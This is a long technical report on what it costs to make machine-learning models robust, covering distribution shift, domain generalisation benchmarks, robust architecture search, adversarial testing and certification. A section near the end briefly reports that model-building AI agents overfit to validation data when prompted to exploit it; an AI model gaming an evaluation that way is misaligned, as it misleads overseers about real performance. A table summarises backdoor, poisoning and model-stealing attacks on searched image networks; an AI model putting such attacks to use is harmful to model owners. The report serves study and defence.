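On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. A developer who trained a single copy could easily have got one that scored 17% or one that scored 22%, and it would have been almost impossible to predict which from its score on ordinary pictures. Other shifts don't expose such differences. On the brightness and ObjectNet tests in the table, all the copies lost similar amounts of accuracy.

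The team found the same problem in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. Fifteen versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a combined measure of precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. The versions had relied to different degrees on when and how staff ordered tests, which varies between hospitals. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without timestamps scored as well as usual on familiar data. A developer who knows which clue to remove may therefore lose no accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 11 to 12 points.

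### What it adds to train several models

A careful developer trains N models and keeps the one that does best on a stress test, a set of inputs that imitates the expected change. If one training run costs C and one stress test costs T, the extra cost is

(N − 1) × C + N × T

Amazon's estimate of C for the lender's table is $2.30 to $9.20, so training ten models instead of one adds $21 to $83. On Google's service, the final model in the worked example takes 12 minutes to train, which costs about $4.25 at the basic rate. If the lender could repeat only that step, nine more copies would add $38. For an image model that costs $5.19, nine more copies would add $47. Training ten models takes ten times as much computation as training one, about the same increase as ten-step adversarial training. T is close to zero for tables because Amazon does not charge extra for scoring batches of up to 5 GB,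 though someone still has to design the test.

The gain from each extra model shrinks quickly as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five models beats the average by about 1.2 standard deviations, the best of ten by 1.5 and the best of fifty by 2.2. For pixelated pictures, picking the best of ten copies of ResNet-50 would raise the expected score from 19.7% to about 23.4%, and another forty copies would add less than two points. The best score is also partly luck, so the developer needs fresh test data to check it. BiT's 55.5% suggests that a larger network with broader pretraining helps much more than picking the best seed.

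The stress test may be worth more than the choice among seeds, because a firm that learns its model gets four in five pixelated pictures wrong can decide not to use it. D'Amour and colleagues found that doing well on one stress test is weak evidence that a model will do well on others, so each test has to match a change the firm expects.

The lender's cheapest test uses data it already has. Its 30,000 validation rows include about 1,500 self-employed borrowers, enough to measure accuracy for that group to within about two percentage points. Before the broker sends any freelancers, the lender could break down accuracy by occupation and see that it is only 76% for the self-employed.

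### What the other remedies consume

For pictures, the main cost of adding data from more settings is paying people to label them. If a worker takes ten seconds per picture and costs $20 an hour, 50,000 labels cost about $2,800, more than 500 times Amazon's price for training on them. Loan data takes longer to collect because the lender must wait to see whether each loan is repaid. To measure accuracy to within three percentage points for a group missing from its data, such as people with no credit history, the lender needs roughly 780 finished loans. If it makes 780 trial loans of $5,000, a fifth default and it recovers half of each bad loan, it loses $390,000 before counting the interest that the other borrowers pay. The labeling and loan figures are assumptions, but the computing bill would be tiny compared with any plausible estimate of these costs.

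**Augmentation** adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured pictures, so that the model stops relying on whatever the alterations change. It takes some processor time but no new labels. It works when the developer can name changes that don't change the right answer. That is easy for photographs but much harder for loan applications, where a different income may well change the right decision.

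**Reweighting groups.** A small group has little influence on the average loss that ordinary training minimises. A well-known alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in g ]

It needs about as much computing as ordinary training, but the developer usually has to know each row's group. It also uses the data less efficiently. If the lender simply weights its 120,000 training rows so that the 6,000 self-employed borrowers make up half of the total weight, each of them counts 19 times as much as an employee. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls to about 22,800 rows.

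An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Ten networks need ten times the computation of one network for training and, unless the developer compresses them into one, for every prediction. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging in models that handle a shift badly may do worse than carefully choosing one good model. Disagreement between an ensemble's models can still give a useful warning without labels. Pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary pictures and on 51% of ObjectNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

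**Monitoring and retraining.** Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, describe the continuing work: watch the model's performance, retrain it on new data when it degrades, and keep a record of each version of the data and the model. They add that extra checks can slow predictions down. With the prices quoted earlier, the lender's computing bill would look like this:

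| Measure | Assumption | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models instead of one | nine more Amazon training runs | $21 to $83, once |
| Monthly retraining | twelve Amazon training runs | $28 to $110 a year |
| Daily drift check | one machine hour at $0.408 | $149 a year |
| Larger ensemble | one more endpoint, always on | about $3,600 a year |

Alarms also take up staff time. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and even a real shift may be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested ways to detect harmful shifts on 14 datasets, including one on credit default, and the damage from the shifts ranged from none to catastrophic. Retraining can also come too late, because defaults are slow to appear.

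### Special training methods on images

Many training methods are meant to make models work in unfamiliar settings, or domains. Most push a network to rely on patterns that hold in every training domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares eight such methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image collections. One, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The software trains a model on three of these styles, tests it on the fourth, and repeats the process until each style has served as the test.

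Every method used the same networks and image alterations and was tested with 20 random choices of settings. The researchers ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains. The best special method, CORAL, which aligns the statistics of the network's internal features across domains, averaged 67.2%. Six of the eight special methods did worse than ordinary training.

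These averages come from choosing settings on held-back data from the training domains, much as the cloud services do. The researchers also tried choosing settings on data from the test domain. On Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a misleading clue, a method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM) then reached 70.2% accuracy, against 58.5% for ordinary training. Without that data, both scored about 52%. IRM helped here only when the developer already had labelled examples from the new setting.

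One criticism of DomainBed comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), which argues that the standard definition of the task sets no rule for pretrained weights and considers only a single test domain. If a network was pretrained on images similar to those in the test domain, that domain is not really new to it. This makes DomainBed a weaker measure of how models handle unfamiliar data, though cloud customers also start from pretrained image networks.

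Later studies mostly agree with the original result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of pooled training "a persistent puzzle" and quotes a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of it, ERM++, beat all recent special methods on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, averaged over four of the DomainBed collections, ordinary training scored 59.8% with a ResNet-50 and the SAGM method scored 61.9% with the same network. Ordinary training with a newer network, DeiT-S, also scored 61.9%, although it was about 5 points worse than the ResNet-50 on wildlife pictures.

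*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own method on three collections. But its experiments kept most of the network frozen, and ordinary training reached only 62.2% on PACS under that setup, compared with 85.7% in DomainBed. Gains over such a low baseline may not hold when the whole network is trained.

### Special training methods on tables

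The lender's data are a table, and the evidence for this kind of data comes mainly from Gardner, Popović and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a real shift, such as a new region or a different type of hospital admission, and compared 19 methods, tuning each for 100 trials.

Well-tuned boosted trees, the kind of model that automatic services often choose, lost between 1.3 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. They lost 22.6 points on a task predicting whether borrowers would repay home-equity credit, where the test borrowers came from a different band of estimated risk than the training borrowers. The researchers chose tasks with a measurable fall, so these figures don't show how much accuracy usually falls.

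No method consistently beat boosted trees on the shifted data. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted data, but mainly by doing worse on familiar data. A lender who judged them by that gap alone would pay for a less accurate model and think it more robust. However, the robust methods ran on simple neural networks, which may partly explain their poor results. In a first attempt, Gardner and colleagues combined robust training with better networks, but the overall result did not change.

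Models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on shifted data. This helps cloud customers, who already pay for the ordinary search that produces a well-tuned model. The change in the share of positive outcomes also mattered a great deal. Together with accuracy on familiar data, it explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the most common shift in its five tabular datasets was a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. Reweighting old rows can do little about this, because few or none of them show the new relationship. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that robust training has proved ineffective against real shifts in tabular data, and instead adapts the model to the new setting.

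A newer option is the tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables. It takes the customer's labelled rows as context and predicts new rows without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks. All nine did worse under shift, with the area under the ROC curve falling by 0.003 to 0.060.

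Those falls in area under the curve are much smaller than the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on home-equity credit, one of the three tasks, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The area under the curve measures only ranking, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off between approval and refusal. When the overall default rate changes, the ranking may hold up while the old cut-off becomes badly wrong. A lender could then probably recover much of its accuracy by resetting the cut-off, which takes far fewer labelled loans than training a new model.

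Some of these models also need expensive hardware. One of them, LimiX, could not use a whole table of 11,807 training rows and 17 columns at once on a graphics card with 47 GB of memory. Another, Mitra, accepts at most 10,000 training rows, but the lender has 120,000.

### Data and testing, or better algorithms?

DomainBed and TableShift held the data fixed and found that special methods added little. Neither measured what the same money would have achieved if spent on data, so they only partly support what these studies seem to suggest, which is that a firm should spend its money on varied data and testing.

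*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, again with coloured digits. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69.0% on shifted data and the best special method reached 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, they reached 90.0% and 91.5%. Quadrupling the data improved ordinary training by 21 points, while using the special method instead added 5.5 points with 500 examples and 1.5 with 2,000. Digits are an unusually easy problem, so gains on real data may not be this large.

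Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, using tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. On diagnosing motor faults under unfamiliar operating conditions, ordinary training scored 69.9% and a method called MOOSA scored 78.2%, a large gain that required no extra data. However, a model trained on data from the new conditions scored 99.9%, so MOOSA closed little more than a quarter of the gap. It would also have been hard to pick the right method beforehand, because MBCD, which did best in two of the four comparisons on kitchen videos, came last on motors, behind ordinary training.

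*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) provides the most relevant counter-evidence for a lender. In a simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small groups made up the other 10%. TabPFN, a widely used tabular foundation model, averaged 66% accuracy across the four groups but 31% on the worst. TabPFN predicts by giving weight to similar labelled rows, and for the small groups it gave most of the weight to rows from other groups.

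Kim and colleagues' remedy first sorts the rows into likely groups, so the customer does not have to label them. It then applies group DRO to just 8,320 parameters that control the weighting, 0.016% of the network's total. In the simulation, test rows from the small groups placed a median of 23% of their weight on their own group before the adjustment and 56% after it. On five collections of tabular data, the adjusted model was on average substantially more accurate for the worst group than the original TabPFN, and its average accuracy across groups stayed competitive. Worst-group accuracy also improved on census data about income. The adjustment takes much less time than ordinary fine-tuning.

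This result is consistent with TableShift because the two studies measure different things. TableShift compares overall accuracy in the new population, which may hardly change when a method helps a small group. For a lender worried about its self-employed applicants, accuracy for that group is the better measure.

The case for putting data and testing first is therefore stronger when a firm can get examples of the new conditions. The lender can split its validation score by group today, stress-test ten models for less than $100 in computing, and start collecting repayment records from the broker's first customers. Group reweighting is cheap enough to try as one more candidate, as long as the lender judges it on the worst-served group as well as the average. Repayment records from a future recession don't exist yet, so to prepare for one the lender has to rely on data from past downturns,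 stress tests with invented cases, and monitoring to detect when the model can no longer be trusted.

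## What happens when automatic search must also find robust models

An automatic service trains many candidate models and keeps one, so the computing needed for robustness depends on how many candidates get adversarial training. With ten attack steps, this training takes up to 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. Adversarially training all 100 candidates in a search takes about ten times as much computing as running an ordinary search and adversarially training only the winner. Training only the winner this way works if an ordinary search finds networks that adversarial training can make robust, but some evidence suggests that ordinary searches tend to pick unusually fragile networks.

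### How a search scores its candidates

Many neural architecture searches design a small block, or cell, and stack copies of it to build the network. Each connection inside the cell performs one operation, such as a 3×3 convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. Even a cell with six connections and five possible operations for each has 5⁶ = 15,625 versions.

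Fully training every candidate model would take far too long, so search methods estimate how good each one is. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) surveys the common shortcuts. Some methods train one large network that contains all the candidates, which share its weights. Others predict a candidate's accuracy from earlier results or from measurements that need no training.

DARTS, a widely copied method, uses a shared network. It keeps every possible operation on every connection and gives each operation o a weight that depends on its score, α:

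weight of o = exp(α_o) / sum of exp(α) over all operations on that connection

It then alternates between two steps:

1. It adjusts the network's ordinary weights, θ, to reduce the loss on the training data.
2. It adjusts the operation scores, α, to reduce the loss on the validation data.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection. Ideally, it would train the network to completion before every change to the scores. To save time, it takes a single training step instead, so it evaluates each layout partway through training. This gives layouts that learn quickly an advantage over those that learn slowly but end up just as good.

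### Searched and hand-designed networks under attack

In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared networks from ten search methods with seven designed by people, such as ResNet and DenseNet. They trained all 17 with the same settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks found by search were often slightly more accurate, scoring 96.7% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10, against 95.1% to 96.8% for the human-designed ones.

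The team then used PGD to push 1,000 test pictures towards a chosen wrong class, which was the class the network ranked second in the easy case and last in the hard case. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks more than 90% of the time in the easy case and more than 75% in the hard case. It succeeded less often against the manual networks at every perturbation budget, but the gap shrank as the budget grew and the success rate against both groups approached 100%. An attack that could only query the networks also worked better on the searched ones.

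The searched networks often failed on the same pictures. With a budget of 4, more than 300 of the 1,000 pictures fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than 10 fooled seven manual ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a picture had to fool every manual network but only some of the searched ones. Still, if a cloud provider's search gives thousands of customers similar network layouts, one attack might work on many of them.

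Pang and colleagues also tried four other kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Gives some training examples random labels | With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels changed, searched networks lost 4 points more accuracy |
| Backdoor | Alters the model so that a hidden pattern triggers a chosen answer | Close to 100% success on most searched networks on CIFAR-10, which lost under 3 points of clean accuracy |
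| Stealing | Queries the model and trains a copy on its answers | With 8,000 queries, copies of two searched networks were closer than copies of two manual ones |
| Membership inference | Guesses whether an example was in the training data | Area under the ROC curve over 0.05 higher for searched networks on CIFAR-100, and close to chance for manual ones |

### Does fast learning make a network fragile?

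Pang and colleagues argue that searched networks are easier to attack because the search favors networks that learn quickly. A network learns quickly when its loss changes smoothly, so that the slope at one point is a good guide to nearby points, and when different training examples give similar slopes. Before training, the slopes varied less than a hundredth as much in the searched networks as in the manually designed ones. An attacker also follows slopes, so the properties that speed up training also help the attack.

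The layouts fit this account. Most of the searched cells were wide and shallow, with a longest path averaging just under three connections, and many had several skip connections, which pass gradients back through the network with little distortion. Layouts drawn at random from the same search space did not show the same fragility in the backdoor and membership tests, which suggests that the selection, not the search space, causes it.

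The role of smoothness is less certain. ADVRUSH, one of the robust search methods in Gambella and colleagues' survey, deliberately looks for networks whose loss is smoother around each input. On a rough surface, an attack can miss a harmful change that exists, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. The query-only attack could miss such changes too, because it also estimates slopes. Part of the measured gap may therefore exist because the manual networks are harder to attack with these methods, rather than because they are more robust.

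The team tested two remedies on DARTS, deeper cells and fewer skip connections. The table gives the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Easy case | Hard case | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% |
| Deeper cells | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| Convolutions instead of skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% |

A developer can rewire a finished cell or change the search itself. The search can produce deeper cells by taking five training steps, instead of one, before each change to the operation scores. If a training step takes about as long as a change to the scores, the search then takes three times as long. Pang and colleagues call the added search time and lost accuracy "non-trivial". Deeper networks are harder to fit to clean data, and both changes made poisoning more damaging. With both, the attack still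 succeeded about two-thirds of the time in the hard case, so the remedies can't replace adversarial training.

### Automatic tools on degraded pictures

A model with a good validation score can also perform poorly when its input has ordinary faults. In *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems*, Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2020) gave three free tools, AutoKeras, TPOT and H2O, up to six hours each to build a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. AutoKeras searches for neural networks, while TPOT and H2O mostly combine other kinds of model, such as decision trees. They then added heavy random noise to the test pictures or rotated them by any angle.

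| Tool | Unaltered | Noisy | Rotated | Noisy, after training on noisy pictures | Rotated, after training on rotated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoKeras with augmentation | 94.5% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| H2O | 90.5% | 44.9% | 23.3% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| TPOT | 88.2% | 49.2% | 23.6% | 78.2% | 76.0% |

AutoKeras was the most accurate on unaltered pictures and the least accurate on noisy ones, where it did little better than guessing. Its augmentation included crops and mirror images but no noise. Longer searches did not reliably help. With little search time, H2O sometimes returned a simple boosted-tree model, which handled heavy noise better than the large combinations of models it built in longer runs.

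Training on degraded pictures improved robustness far more than choosing a different tool, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 6 to 20 points. It also needs enough data. On a set of only 1,797 handwritten digits, TPOT scored 88.7% on noisy pictures after training on clean ones but 83.8% after training on noisy ones, probably because the noise left too few readable examples. Halvari and colleagues suggest that future tools optimize explicitly for robustness and let users choose how much accuracy to give up for it.

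### Scoring every candidate

In the most thorough approach, the service trains each candidate adversarially, attacks it on held-out data, combines its clean and robust accuracy into one score, and uses the scores to choose the next candidates. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this training and testing for a whole search space, covering all 6,466 distinct versions of the six-connection cell on three datasets with three random seeds each. This took about 107,000 GPU hours, or just under two hours per trained network.

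Most robust searches use shortcuts. RobNet gives candidates only a few epochs of adversarial training, and RACL uses the operation scores to estimate how strongly a layout reacts to small changes in its input. Gambella and colleagues list times for some adversarial searches, ranging from 0.5 to 4.3 GPU-days. They also warn in their survey that robust networks tend to be large, which is a less visible cost. A standard wide network has 3.3 times as many weights as a ResNet-18 and gains only about 5% in robust accuracy. The larger network makes every prediction more expensive for the customer.

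Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, avoid adversarial training during the search altogether. They train each candidate in the ordinary way, attack it with a single step and score it with

F = (1 + β²) × C × A / (C + β² × A)

Here C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. This is a version of the F1 score, and with β = 4 it gives clean accuracy 16 times as much weight as A. The best candidate had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, for a score of 0.80.

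That score was misleading, because after longer ordinary training A rose to 47.9% against the single-step attack but was only 0.1% against a 20-step attack. The team then adversarially trained both the winner and NSGA-Net, the older searched network they had started from. Under AutoAttack, A was 40.4% for the winner and 47.1% for NSGA-Net. The winner did better, by 71.0% to 60.8%, when the budget limited the combined size of all the changes. It also has eight times as many weights as NSGA-Net, and Valentim and colleagues think different training settings might suit it better.

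Results from Wu and colleagues help explain why the search picked a network that responded poorly to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they measured how closely other rankings of layouts correlated with the ranking by accuracy under a multi-step attack after adversarial training. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly.

| Score after ordinary training | Rank correlation with robust accuracy after adversarial training |
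|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.97 |
| Accuracy under a single-step attack | 0.94 |
| Accuracy under a multi-step attack | 0.38 |

In this search space, a network's clean accuracy predicted its robustness after adversarial training slightly better than its accuracy under a single-step attack did. Accuracy under the multi-step attack was a poor predictor, probably because that attack defeats nearly every ordinarily trained network, so their scores differ too little to rank them.

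### Restricting the search

A developer can instead set rules before the search starts, such as a minimum cell depth or a limit on skip connections. The service then removes the layouts that break them, searches the rest for accuracy as usual and trains the winner. This adds almost no computation to scoring, but a poorly chosen rule can exclude robust layouts. The ten most robust layouts in Wu and colleagues' study mostly used 3×3 convolutions, yet on one of the six connections a skip was the most common choice. A ban on skip connections would have excluded many of these layouts.

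For tables, the developer can restrict the columns that a model may use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robusta*, automate this choice and also score each set of columns for robustness:

1. The software starts with no columns and adds one from several ranked lists. Some lists rank columns by how well they predict the answer, and others also consider how much an attack exploits them.
2. It trains a model on the chosen columns.
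3. It adds the share of wrong answers to an estimate of how often random noise turns right answers into wrong ones.
4. It continues until five more columns bring no improvement. Over many rounds, it learns which lists to draw from.

On SpamBase, a table of e-mail data, the software kept four columns. Accuracy on clean data was 77.3%, compared with 91.7% for a standard selection method, but accuracy under attack was 68.0%, compared with 18.1%. A lender might similarly ignore stated income and rely on credit-bureau records.

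These figures probably overstate the robustness, because the adversarial examples were prepared on a second model, and attacking the real model directly would usually do more damage. The paper's largest gain over rival methods, 22 points, was on CIFAR-10, where the software chose among features from two networks. One of those networks had already gone through adversarial training, so the computation behind much of the robustness was done before the search began.

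### Hardening only the winner

Three IBM researchers, Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), proposed the simplest route in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*. They ran an ordinary search, kept the winning model with its trained weights, and continued training it while gradually raising the share of adversarial images from none to half and the perturbation budget from 1 to 16. Without these gradual increases, the training often collapsed. They compared the result on CIFAR-10 with an earlier search that had scored candidates for robustness.

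| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 93.3% | 0.0% | about 1 day |
| Search that scores robustness | 93.2% | 46.3% | about 14 days |
| Ordinary search, then hardening | 82.8% | 46.4% | about 2 days |

The saving is easy to calculate in general. Let one unit be the computing for one ordinary training run, N the number of candidates and M the overhead of adversarial training. With N = 100 and M = 11:

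- Training every candidate adversarially takes N × M = 1,100 units.
- Searching as usual and retraining the winner takes N + M = 111 units.

Hardening the winner therefore adds only 11% to a search that takes 100 units. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment it added about 100%, from one day to two. A likely reason is that searches train their candidates only briefly. Suppose each of the 100 candidates gets a tenth of a full training run, and the winner then gets a full one:

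| Method | Search | Final training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Adversarial training for the winner only | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Adversarial training throughout | 110 | 11 | 121 |

Hardening the model that the search selects now nearly doubles the cost of an ordinary build, and a fully robust search costs 5.8 times as much as hardening the selected model. Rawat and colleagues describe their own saving as fivefold, but the times they list imply that it is sevenfold.

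Testing candidates takes much less computing than training them robustly. In the NERO-Net search, many candidates trained on 43,000 pictures for about 50 epochs, and the software attacked at most 3,500 other pictures. Even a ten-step attack on those would take about 1% of the computing used for training, so a provider could show robustness scores to every customer. *OmniForce* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform from the Chinese online retailer JD whose robustness evaluation service lets users choose a model on accuracy and robustness together. Such scores help most when the list includes some hardened models, because a strong attack cuts the accuracy of almost all ordinary networks to near zero.

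### What the cheap route gives up

Choosing a network layout without regard to robustness seems to lower robust accuracy only slightly. Wu and colleagues ran several search methods on their results for CIFAR-10. When the best method searched on clean accuracy, it found layouts that averaged 47.8% robust accuracy under a multi-step attack. Searching on robust accuracy raised this to 48.1%, and the best layout in the whole space had 48.2%. The clean scores came from networks that already had adversarial training, so this does not exactly reproduce an ordinary search. Rankings by clean and robust accuracy also differ more near the top, where the choice matters. Searching on robust accuracy may help more in larger search spaces.

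The loss of clean accuracy looks much larger, as Rawat and colleagues' hardened network was more than 10 points less accurate on unmodified pictures than the network from the robust search. But the latter's 93.2% clean accuracy and 46.3% robust accuracy would be a remarkable result for 2019, when that search appeared. By comparison, the multi-step training that did best in the FastAT Benchmark reached 82.4% and 50.5%. Rawat and colleagues measured robustness with PGD alone, and a stronger set of attacks might lower the two methods' scores by different amounts.

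Results also vary widely between datasets. Rawat and colleagues applied the same procedure to 11 image tasks and 9 text tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, the hardened network lost under 2 points of clean accuracy and reached 87.2% robust accuracy. On STL10, a set of photographs, it lost 27 points of clean accuracy. On Food101, which has pictures of 101 dishes, it lost 13 points and classified only 6% of attacked pictures correctly. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the reported robust accuracy of 70.46% is slightly higher than the clean accuracy of 70.40%, which should be impossible. The model may give nearly every sentence the same answer, which an attack would rarely change.

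Some winners also perform poorly after hardening. When Pang and colleagues trained their 17 networks adversarially, the one from DARTS did about as well as the manual designs, but others, such as the one from DrNAS, were less accurate and less robust. A service could reduce this risk by hardening its five best candidates and comparing them under attack. That would take 100 + 5 × 11 = 155 units, about a seventh of what hardening all 100 would take. The winner for the lender's table may well be a set of decision trees, which needs a different hardening method.

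### Agents that build models

AI agents search by writing code, looking at the results and revising their design. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports only small gaps between validation scores and scores on fresh held-out data across eight datasets, a sign that the agents did not tailor models too closely to the validation data. The same agents did overfit when prompted to exploit that data. A simple precaution is to tell the agent only whether its score improved, which reduced performance little or not at all.

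Models usually find new data of the same kind easier to handle than changed conditions. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours to build models that diagnose machines or predict when they will fail, then tested the models on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. The benchmark covers 24 datasets, and its score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that a model removes, with a minimum of zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 43.0, and the AutoML systems scored less than half that.

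An average Astra run took 32 minutes of active time and used 2.8 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, a run costs $14, about half the price of an ordinary cloud build. Astra's advantage came mostly from experimenting on each machine's data. Plans it wrote without seeing any data were only slightly more useful than those of a weaker agent.

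Almost 9% of Astra's runs, and 21% of those by the smaller GPT-6 Luna, produced a model that was worse than the baseline. The standard score counts all of these as zero, however bad they are. When Chen and colleagues let scores fall as low as −100, Astra's average dropped to 33.8, below the 37.7 of the Chinese model Kimi K3, though this difference is within the noise. Before giving a customer a model, a service that used agents would therefore need to test it on data from conditions the agent had not seen.

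## What testing, documentation and staff time cost

Testing a small image model against a standard set of attacks costs a few dollars in computing. The staff time to plan the tests, find new data and write up the results costs far more. The most detailed estimate, from a 2021 study for the European Commission, puts work on one system's robustness and accuracy at €10,733 a year, about 400 times the $30 price of an ordinary cloud build.

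### A test from start to finish

For the lender, a robustness test would have five steps:

1. The lender decides what the model should withstand. It might choose a dishonest broker, with a perturbation budget of 5% on income and three months on time in the current job, and a rise in self-employed applicants. It also sets a pass mark for each.
2. It attacks the model within the budget and runs it on data that imitate the expected shift.
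3. It collects and labels new cases if the old ones don't cover the shift.
4. It repeats the tests whenever it retrains the model.
5. It records the model version, the data, the settings, the results and anything it did not test.

The attack in step 2 can be almost free when the broker can change only two columns, income and time in the job. Steps of 1% give 11 versions of the income, and steps of one month give 7 versions of the time in the job, so each application has 77 versions. The 30,000 validation rows therefore need 2.3 million predictions. The file would be about 600 MB, well under the 5 GB that Amazon scores at no extra charge. If the model consists of decision trees, the lender can make the test exhaustive by trying one value from each interval between the points where the trees split the data.

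Testing a model against adversarial attacks requires no new labels, because a change within the allowed limit is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. Tests for distribution shift often do require new labels, which can be expensive. The lender, for example, would lose $390,000 on trial loans to get them.

Labelling a fresh test set after every change to a model soon becomes impractical if the permitted failure rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million cases, a firm needs about three million test cases with no failures. At ten seconds a label and $20 an hour, each test set would cost about $167,000 to label. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues call such testing prohibitively expensive for large models in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024). They instead attack the model deliberately and predict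 failures from a much smaller sample, using survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long patients live or machine parts last. This saves a lot of labelling, but the quality of the prediction is limited by the quality of the attacks.

### Computing for a standard set of attacks

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make robustness tests harder to pass by accident. It runs four attacks in sequence, and the developer has no settings to tune:

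- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a version that pushes the input towards particular wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square, which makes random changes to square patches and needs only the model's outputs.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes this history and gives running times on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. The prices in the table assume that the GPU costs $4 an hour.

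| Network | AutoAttack time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,080 s | $1.20 |
| WRN-28 | 2,310 s | $2.57 |
| WRN-70 | 5,420 s | $6.02 |

The times are only a rough guide, because Talluri elsewhere gives about 360 seconds for a full AutoAttack run. Either way, the test costs little compared with an hour of a specialist's time. For the ResNet-18, it takes about as long as the 1,200 seconds estimated earlier for ordinary training, although the hardware may differ.

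AutoAttack still takes about 100 times as long as a simpler test, a 20-step PGD attack, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022). That paper's own attack gave comparable results in 3% of AutoAttack's time. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) attributes most of the delay to the part of AutoAttack that targets particular classes. Running a quick attack first made the whole sequence up to twice as fast, presumably because pictures that fool the model early can skip the slow part.

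Some unusual models take much longer to test. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) examines models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before classifying it. An attacker has to work through that problem too. On an older GPU, AutoAttack took about 427 seconds per input, so 1,000 inputs would take about five days.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

Unlike an attack, certification aims to prove that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. The most flexible method is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier:

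1. The software makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each.
2. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.
3. From the share of copies with that answer, the software calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of the share it would find with unlimited copies.
4. It certifies the prediction against all changes smaller than the radius r:

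r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The radius limits the combined size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With σ = 0.5, a p of 61% gives a radius of 0.14, and a p of 84% gives 0.5.

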